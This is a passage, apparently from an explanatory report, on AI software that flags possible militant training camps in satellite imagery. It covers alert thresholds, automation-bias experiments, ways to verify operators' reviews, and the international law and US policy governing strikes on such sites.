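The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.1% if a miss is 999 times as bad. The same reasoning applies to the three thresholds in the first table. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds three more camps and adds about 1,800 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 600 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 12,000 times as bad.

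The rule works only if the network's score is an accurate probability, which it may not be. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds fail when a model's probabilities are overconfident or otherwise inaccurate. A change in the base rate alone can make them inaccurate. If a network learned from equal numbers of camps and other places, a score of 99% might be accurate for that mixture. In the example's search area, which has about 40,000 ordinary tiles for each camp, the same evidence would imply a probability of only about 0.25%. The Missouri search for missile sites kept only tiles that scored above 99%, yet nearly all of its roughly 2,100 candidates were false alarms.

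An agency may also be unable to examine every alert the rule recommends. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes between decisions that people can make independently and those where they must ration a fixed number of places. If the camp agency has staff for only about 200 alerts, it can examine only the highest-scoring ones, which amounts to choosing the high threshold. It will then miss four camps instead of one, however serious it considers a missed camp.

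### Looking again is not striking

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If a false alarm only wastes a minute of an operator's time, examining a place with a 0.45% chance of being a camp makes sense as long as missing a camp is more than about 220 times as bad as wasting that minute. Striking the same place based on the alert would make sense only if leaving a camp alone were about 220 times as bad as bombing a place that was not a camp, which hardly anyone would accept.

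The threshold for striking must therefore be far higher than the threshold for looking. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as leaving a real camp alone, the rule requires a probability of 99%, and even the 88% reached after two independent checks is too low. That 88% would be enough only for someone who considered a wrong strike less than about seven times as bad. A strike must also be lawful, which cannot be established by comparing average harms.

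*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out a medical version with two thresholds. The computer classifies cases below the lower threshold as negative and cases above the upper one as positive, and a person reviews the rest. The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Robbins's example has no upper range in which the software acts, and the operator can be wrong, so passing the review does not show that a place has reached the threshold for a strike.

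Some uncertain cases may deserve a look even if they fall below the lower threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost rule to warnings of computer intrusions, but also sends analysts some warnings just below the threshold when the model is very uncertain. This is reasonable when the result is another look, but applying the same policy to strikes would make uncertainty a reason to attack.

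### A moral judgement before the first image

Someone has to decide how bad a miss and a false alarm would be, and they can't work that out from a satellite image. The harm from a miss depends on what the people at the camp would go on to do and whom they might hurt. A false alarm can do more than waste the operator's time, because even the careful operator accepts 5% of the false alarms, and one of those places might be a wedding. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore weighing the possible victims of an attack against the possible victims of a mistaken strike, before any operator has seen an image. An engineer who leaves the threshold at the usual 50% is also making this choice, because that setting treats both mistakes as equally bad.

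Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that people should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

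The best-known reply came from Richard Jeffrey in 1956. He held that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One reason is that people may use the same hypothesis for purposes that call for different levels of certainty. The two thresholds for looking and striking illustrate this. If the software reported a probability of 0.45%, the agency could decide to look, a commander could decide not to strike, and the engineers would not have to make either decision.

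Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability must accept the hypothesis that it is the right probability, which raises the same problem. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by Heather Douglas, showed that such judgements also enter earlier stages of research. Douglas discussed studies of dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. How they classified the borderline slides affected how dangerous dioxin appeared. The people who label training images for the camp software face a similar choice when a group of tents is ambiguous.

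Jeffrey's advice works better for the strike than for the search. A commander can consider one place and its probability, but nobody can assess 400,000 tiles individually, so someone has to set a cut-off that determines which tiles a person sees. The agency can still show the operator the probability with each image. An operator who knows that only about one alert in 220 is real has more reason to look for signs of a wedding than one who sees only the words "training camp".

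## Checking an alert: how well operators catch the machine's mistakes

In Robbins's example, the operator discovers the wedding by looking more closely at the flagged image. A careful operator would also check earlier images of the same place to see when the tents arrived, and a newer one to see whether they were still there. The operator might also ask for drone video or other evidence, such as intercepted calls and reports from people who know the area. The operator then either dismisses the alert or passes the site on to the people who decide whether to strike.

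Each source provides only some information about a gathering. The table gives general expectations, which vary with equipment and region.

| Source | What it can show about a gathering | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged image | Tents, vehicles and perhaps a dense crowd | Who the people are and what they are doing |
| Earlier images | When the tents appeared, and whether anyone used the site before | Why people came |
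| A newer image | Whether the gathering has broken up | What happened between the two images |
| Drone video | Movement over minutes or hours, such as drills or dancing | Intentions, and anything inside the tents |
| Intercepted calls | Names, plans and sometimes the reason for the gathering | Whether the speakers are at the site |
| People who know the area | Who owns the land, and whether a family is holding a wedding | Whether the informant is mistaken or lying |

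A newer image may be the best cheap way to check whether a suspected camp is a wedding. Waiting for one does little harm unless the people at the site are about to attack someone. Even drone video that clearly showed rifles would not settle the question, because wedding guests in some regions bring rifles and fire them into the air to celebrate.

### How an operator can misread the evidence

Robbins names three biases that may prevent a person in the loop from having meaningful control. An operator with automation bias accepts the label "training camp" and does not look for signs of a wedding. Assimilation bias inclines operators to fit what they see into a story they already have. Confirmation bias inclines them to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it.

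The roboticist Noel Sharkey gives an example of assimilation bias. An algorithm recommends a strike, and the operator watches some people load bales of hay onto a truck. The operator, who is looking for terrorists, believes that the bales are rifles. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, uses muckrakes instead of hay, which makes the mistake more plausible. He attributes the mistake to automatic reasoning, a fast kind of thinking that builds a coherent story from fragments without considering other interpretations.

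Both versions are illustrations, but something similar has happened in war. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, includes the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. They seem to have given more weight to their expectation of an attack than to the computer's data.

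People also make such mistakes without a computer. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020) recounts how the team of Lucas Kunce, a US Marine, killed a civilian holding a shoe because they thought he was throwing a grenade. Kunce believes that AI tools might have prevented the death. Removing the software would remove automation bias, but an operator searching for camps would still be inclined to see them.

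### Experiments with unreliable advice

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or warning, such as when an operator accepts a false alarm. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the aid did not report it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong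 but that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

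The students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating on average that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. An operator who says the software makes many mistakes may still not check it.

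The students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. The feeling may not have caused the errors, since students who had relied on the aid might have described it that way afterwards. But the correlation is a reason to doubt that formal responsibility is enough to make an operator check alerts carefully.

The task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) was closer to a drone strike. In the first experiment, 135 people each completed 12 trials. In each trial, the participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether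 to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

Participants' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. They showed some judgement, because they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If they had changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They were also less likely to change their answer if they had first identified civilians.

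Once the symbol had disappeared, the experiment's participants had only their memory to rely on and could not tell by looking at the image whether the robot was right, whereas a camp operator can study the flagged image and ask for another. The results are therefore most relevant when the operator can't tell from the available images what the gathering is. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not intend to model the procedures armed forces use to identify targets.

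*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes another experiment, which tested whether people treat advice differently when it comes from a machine. Adults in nine countries made a judgement in a military identification task and could revise it after receiving advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The descriptions of the adviser's testing and training varied, and a control group received no advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while people with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of operators, a short introduction to AI could make them more trusting without making them better at checking alerts.

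### Whether professionals do better

These participants were mostly students and members of the public, and image analysts differ from them in ways that could affect how well they catch mistakes. Analysts have seen many villages and army camps from above, and may have hours to investigate a site. But they may have commanders who want results, and may have used the software for months without seeing it make a serious mistake.

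Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. The pilots made both omission and commission errors. Some also remembered seeing evidence that was not there but would have fitted their decision, so an operator's later account of a check may be sincere but wrong.

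Radiologists are a closer comparison because they judge images for a living. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced.

Experiments with students can reasonably show whether automation bias exists, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained analyst would accept a false alarm. That rate depends on the images, the software and the time available, so an agency would have to measure it with its own operators.

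### When nearly every alert is false

In most of these experiments the advice was right at least half the time, but in the worked example only about one alert in 220 is real at the camp operator's first review. An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99.5% of the time. The danger at this stage may be that the operator stops expecting to find a camp.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images resembling airport X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Nearly all the candidates on the list in the Missouri search were false, which may be why one novice rejected four real missile sites.

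As a site moves through the process, the errors probably shift from overlooking real camps toward mistaking weddings for camps. Later reviewers know that the software flagged the site and that an operator did not dismiss it. Most sites at that stage may be real camps, or everyone may at least believe they are, which makes it easy to approve the next one. A wedding that looks unusually like a camp would then be least likely to be rejected at the stage closest to a strike.

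### The places the operator never sees

Unless the agency arranges a separate search, even an operator who judges every alert correctly would not find the camps that the software missed.

Marking part of an image can also make people worse at searching the rest of it. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews several experiments with software that draws boxes or circles around suspicious areas. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that people missed twice as many targets when the wrong place was marked as when nothing was marked. Drew and colleagues (2012) tracked people's eyes and found that they searched less of an image when it was marked. An operator who opens a large scene with one box on it may therefore overlook a camp elsewhere in the scene.

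Kneusel and Mozer proposed shading an image according to how likely each part is to contain a target, instead of drawing boxes around a few places. In their first experiment, 25 online workers searched grids of 100 handwritten digits for ten copies of the digit 2. Shading based on even a weak classifier reduced the time to find eight of them from 11.4 to 10.7 seconds. Kneusel and Mozer advise caution about this result because they had compared several measures. They also found that shading worked better than boxes on natural images with a real neural network. In a camp search, shading would let the operator see places that scored just below the alert threshold.

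Shading would not show how many camps the software had missed. An agency could estimate this by having people search part of the area without seeing the alerts, as the three students in the Missouri study did. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals. If the software finds 9 camps, people find 6, and 5 camps are found by both, the estimated total is 9 × 6 / 5, or about 11. Together they have found 10, so about one camp probably remains. The estimate assumes that camps the software has trouble finding are no harder than others for people to find. A camp under trees would be hard for both to find, so the true number of missed camps is probably higher.

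### Whether people and software work better together

In the flight task, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall than those without it, because the aid was usually right. The experiments therefore do not show that people should work without software. But the students who used the aid handled an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, barely more than the 88 the aid got right alone. They gained from its correct advice, but when it was wrong, they contributed much less than they could have.

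The students without the aid responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events on which it failed. If the students with the aid had done as well on those 12 and kept their average of 83 on the rest, they would have scored about 95. The benefit of combining people and software depends on whether people still notice the errors they would have noticed alone.

Thorne, a US Air Force officer, argues that pairing an analyst with AI is currently the most ethical way to choose targets. He expects the software to find possible targets faster and to help analysts foresee a strike's effects on civilians, but he offers no experiment to test this. The Missouri study is fairly strong evidence that software can save people time when finding sites without making them less accurate. But the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls found no clear gain from showing people the software's alerts.

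A large search clearly needs both people and software, because people can't examine every tile and nearly all of the software's alerts are false. But this doesn't show that people using the software are good at judging whether a particular gathering is a wedding, which is what matters before a strike.

Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, calls the human in the loop a "convenient fallacy". He draws on the war in Gaza, where Israeli intelligence officers described reviews of about 20 seconds. His claim is too strong as a generalization, because people caught most errors in some of the studies. But he is right that a rule requiring human approval does not by itself show that anyone checked.

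### Making the check real

An operator needs enough time to examine the site and obtain other evidence, and how much is enough depends on the target. About a second per candidate was enough in the Missouri search, while distinguishing a herders' camp from a training camp may take weeks of images. But having enough time does not ensure that people check. The students in the flight task could have compared an instruction with a gauge at a glance, and they usually did not. People can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in, so a computer record that the operator opened a second image does not prove that the operator considered it.

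Having the operator judge the image before seeing the software's answer may help. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists did worse when marks appeared with the image, mainly because they missed unmarked targets. Marks that appeared after the radiologists' first interpretation had little effect. Participants in the robot experiment also answered before they received advice, but many then changed correct answers. An early judgement is probably more useful if the operator can return to the evidence that supported it. The agency could mix flagged and unflagged images so that an image's arrival on the operator's screen did not reveal the software's answer.

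Evidence used to check an alert should be independent of it. An analyst who asks an informant whether there is a "terrorist camp" in the valley suggests an answer. Asking who is staying there and why would be a better test. The agency should also find out whether an apparently separate report came from someone who had seen the alert.

A second reader's judgement must also be independent, and adding a person does not ensure this. Skitka ran another flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error. However, the partners shared a screen and one also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test two separate readings. People often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many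 errors in detecting brief flashes as people working alone. To avoid this, the second reader should not know the first verdict, or even whether there has been one.

In the same flight experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not clearly reduce commission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid had not announced, so the training would be more useful against false alarms than against misses.

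An agency can measure how well its operators check alerts by planting false alarms among the real ones. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. For the camp search, the planted images would show weddings and herders' camps that people had identified by other means, and would carry the same alert as any other flagged image. These should be difficult cases, since easy ones would make operators look more reliable than they would be with real look-alikes. The system would also need to remove the planted images before anyone could act on them.

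If an operator rejects all of 60 planted false alarms, that is reasonably good evidence that their error rate on such images is below 5%, because an operator who accepted 5% of them would have slightly less than a 5% chance of rejecting all 60. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted images. An operator who dismissed every alert would pass a test made up only of false alarms, so planting images of confirmed camps as well would measure how often operators dismiss real ones.

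Records of how often operators reject alerts can reveal a review that is only a formality, if the agency interprets them correctly. A high rejection rate means little at the first review, where almost every alert is false, but the rate can be very informative at a later review. Suppose that 108 sites reach a second reader and 100 of them are false alarms, as in the worked example. A reader who rejects only five has let at least 95 false alarms through. The record should include the reasons for each decision, written at the time, because pilots' memories of the evidence were unreliable.

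Finally, operators must be able to refuse without being punished. Suppose an operator expects serious blame for dismissing a real camp but almost none for forwarding a wedding, because someone else will check it. If they weighed these two errors by the rule that determines when the software should raise an alert, they would forward nearly every doubtful site. Should the next reviewer reason the same way, several people could approve a site without any of them believing it was a camp.

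The evidence is mixed on whether holding operators accountable makes them check more. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But making some pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect. More conscientious pilots may have both felt more accountable and checked more. An agency can't assume that naming the operator as the responsible person will make the operator more careful.

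## From a confirmed camp to a strike: who must decide, and by what rules

After an operator concludes that a flagged site is a training camp, armed forces usually divide the decision to attack it among several people. They ask whether the site is a lawful target, who else a strike would hurt and whether the strike is worth making. Most of what outsiders know about this procedure comes from the United States.

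A planned strike can require a long chain of approvals. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when seven decision-makers, including the president, all had to approve a planned strike. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and no intelligence could contradict this. For defensive strikes, which protect US or partner forces in imminent danger, a regional command can typically give approval on its own.

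The table shows the usual steps of a planned strike, though they overlap in practice and titles differ between countries. The articles are from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Step | Who is responsible for it | Main question | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Intelligence analysts | Is this a military target? | Distinguish fighters from civilians, and presume civilian status in doubt (articles 50 to 52) |
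| Observation over time | Analysts and drone crews | Who comes and goes, and when? | Do everything feasible to verify the target (article 57) |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Targeting specialists | Whom else would the weapon hurt? | Take feasible precautions to limit that harm (article 57) |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer | Would the strike be lawful? | Make legal advisers available to commanders (article 82) |
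| Approval | A commander with the authority to strike | Should the strike go ahead? | Do not cause excessive civilian harm (articles 51 and 57) |
| Last look | The drone crew, and anyone else who can stop the strike | Has anything changed? | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful (article 57) |

### Identifying the target and watching it

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A camp where an armed group trains its recruits would normally qualify, but an abandoned camp might not, because destroying it would bring little military advantage.

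Under article 51, civilians at a camp lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, issued guidance on who counts as a fighter in an armed group. Under that guidance, a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight continuously may be a lawful target even before his first attack. Cooks, recruiters and instructors are not lawful targets unless they also fight. An operator could therefore correctly identify a training camp where some of the people are still civilians under the ICRC guidance. The United States takes a broader view of who is a member of an armed group.

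If there is doubt, article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and article 52 requires them to presume that a house or a school is not in military use. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, and when the United Kingdom joined the treaty, it stated that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Even so, the presumption means that analysts need positive evidence that the people are fighters, and seeing no signs of a wedding is not enough. An alert from software whose alerts are nearly all false is very little evidence that they are.

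Analysts and drone crews may then watch the site for days or weeks to learn its "pattern of life", such as who sleeps there and when children pass by. This helps them check the identification and find the time when a strike would endanger the fewest bystanders. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If nobody at the site seems about to attack, waiting a week for another satellite image is practicable, so the law probably requires it.

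### Estimating the harm to civilians

Targeting specialists estimate how many civilians the strike would hurt. Under the method the US military described in the 2010s, they calculate how far the weapon's effects would reach from the aim point and look for civilian buildings within that distance. If they find any, they consider a smaller weapon or a different fuse. If the risk remains, they estimate casualties from the number of people who usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. These figures help little with a group of tents, so the estimate for a camp depends heavily on what the drone crews have seen.

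The estimate also assumes the identification is correct. Suppose 40 people are at a site that has an 88% chance of being a camp, the figure reached after two independent checks in the worked example. The specialists assume it is a camp with no civilians there, so they report an estimate of zero. But if the other 12% is the chance of a wedding, the expected number of civilian deaths from a strike that killed everyone is 0.12 × 40, or nearly five. The real number would be either zero or 40. Because the zero depends on the operator's judgement that the site is a camp, a commander who takes it as further evidence of a camp is counting that judgement twice.

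Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of gutting the offices and procedures the US military had set up to reduce and respond to civilian harm. If so, fewer people are available to question such an estimate before a strike or find out afterwards that it was wrong.

### The lawyer, the commander and the crew

Military lawyers review the intelligence on a planned US strike and advise whether the people at the site are lawful targets, but the commander decides. Their advice is a weaker safeguard if they have reason to fear giving unwelcome answers. In February 2025 the administration dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said there should be no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", CBS News reported.

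The commander who approves the strike must judge its proportionality. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula exists for this comparison, and making it doesn't resolve doubts about whether the target is a camp. A commander can't justify a strike by arguing that strikes on similar sites do more good than harm on average, because the duties to verify the target and to presume civilian status apply to each attack.

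Before releasing a weapon, drone crews usually check one last time whether children or other bystanders have entered the area. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not assign this duty specifically to planners and decision-makers, as it does the duty to verify. The United Kingdom understands it to bind anyone with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack, which could include a pilot. The crew may even be able to steer a laser-guided missile to empty ground after launch.

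It is unclear whether these duties apply to Robbins's operator, since someone who only reports a camp may not be among those who "plan or decide upon" an attack under article 57. But a commander can hardly inspect every image personally, so whether the commander fulfils the duty to verify the target depends on how well the operator checked the images.

### States outside the treaty

States not party to Additional Protocol I include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it. The treaty also applies mainly to wars between states, and a campaign against a terrorist group is usually not one.

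But customary international law, which develops from practice that states accept as binding, contains similar rules. In a 2005 study, the ICRC found that distinction, proportionality and precautions are binding in both kinds of war. The United States accepts these principles, but for years the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

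Another dispute is whether the law of armed conflict applies at all. In a country where there is no armed conflict, human rights law permits the state to kill only when this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. A strike on a camp whose recruits are months from any attack would rarely meet that test. The United States relies instead on a 2001 act of Congress that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and it has extended that authority to groups such as the Islamic State. According to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026), US forces relied on this authority when they struck two Islamic State locations in Nigeria in December 2025, with the Nigerian government's consent.

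### Striking a pattern of behaviour

A strike on a camp that software has detected is close to a signature strike, an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern the attacker associates with fighters. A "personality strike", by contrast, targets a known individual.

Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in 2012 that President Obama had approved signature strikes in Pakistan on training camps and suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled. Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too loose. They joked that if the agency saw three men doing jumping jacks, it would think it had found a terrorist training camp.

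Attacking people without knowing their names is not unlawful in itself. Soldiers in ordinary wars do it constantly, identifying the enemy by uniforms, positions and actions. The legal question is whether these signs distinguish fighters from civilians. In a 2013 study of signature strikes, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepted an al-Qaeda training camp as an adequate signature, but not a merely "suspicious" camp in an area that al-Qaeda controlled. The difference is knowing who runs the camp, which a satellite image does not show.

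Becker and Shane also reported that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless evidence cleared them after their deaths. The White House said in 2013 that it did not assume that all such men near a target were combatants. A commander who did assume this before a strike would reverse the presumption in article 50 and, at a wedding, would treat about half the adult guests as targets.

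### The American standard since 2013

US presidents have set their own standards for strikes outside active war zones, partly to go beyond what they take the law to require. The "near certainty" standard comes from President Obama's 2013 rules, the *Presidential Policy Guidance*. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the guidance required near certainty that a "high-value" individual was the lawful target and was at the place of the strike. According to PBS's summary, it also required near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure noncombatants, and the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. The White House set out a separate approval procedure for terrorist targets other than identified high-value individuals. That procedure would have covered a camp full of unknown recruits.

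President Trump replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which kept the requirement of near certainty that noncombatants would not be hurt. But the threat test now applied to the group rather than the particular target, so the recruits at a camp would not have to be dangerous themselves if their organisation was. Agencies could also get advance approval for a whole campaign, though the president still had to approve action against any group not already covered.

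The 2017 rules expressly count objects such as explosives stores as possible terrorist targets, and a camp could also qualify. The published version redacts how certain an agency must be that the target is at the strike location. The rules also let agencies propose exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries included an exception that required near certainty that women and children would be safe, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

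The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* criticises the document for turning legal rules into "a blur of policy and preference". The document's text partly supports this criticism, because it creates no rights enforceable in court and leaves the president free to authorise strikes that depart from it.

President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022. Outside Iraq and Syria, strikes on suspected militants required the president's permission and near certainty that they would not harm civilians (Kokotakis, 2023). The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum* revoked the 2017 rules one country at a time, as officials adopted a plan for each.

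President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, which were still the policy for such strikes when the White House reported on them in February 2026. The near-certainty standard for noncombatants therefore formally remains in force, subject to exceptions. The bigger change is in who applies it. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that senior officers may now attack without White House approval if the targets already have an official terrorist designation. A senior defence official told CBS News that the new approach might weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

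Who a newly detected camp belongs to determines whether the rules allow a strike and whether an officer can approve it without the White House. The published rules do not put a number on "near certainty", but a site with a 12% chance of being something else can hardly meet that standard.

Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the law of war may require almost as much certainty as these policies do in the places they cover. The duty to take feasible precautions supports this view, because a commander away from a battle can usually wait for better evidence. If the argument is right, a president who relaxed the policy would not relax the legal duty by the same amount.

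### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

A separate US policy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which revised a 2012 directive, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

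The department chose the word "appropriate" for its flexibility. The US government told other states in 2018 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances and that a person need not control the weapon manually. The phrase therefore sets no minimum time for looking at an image and does not require an operator to look for evidence against an alert. Other governments use similarly open language. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

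The directive probably does not cover Robbins's software. It excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that searches satellite images in an intelligence office has no weapon. But the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator, so the same program could be covered on an armed drone but not in the office, even though a false alarm could lead to the same strike. Even if the program were covered, it would not face the strictest control, because the special review by senior officials before development and fielding generally applies to autonomous weapons, not semi-autonomous ones.

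CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would close much of the gap, but the definition would also have to specify whether suggesting a target, as the camp software does, counts as selecting it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing categories instead.

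The department may already have changed the directive. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. No updated version appears to have been published by late November. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

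Congress may write the directive's central phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill, approved in committee in June 2026, that would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like. But the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement. This ban could apply to software that only recommends targets, even if nobody calls it a weapon.

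The military has begun to plan for a smaller human role. In April 2026 it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, but did not publish the text. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisages later systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop rather than in it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges lawmakers to ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting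 and how they protect civilians.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

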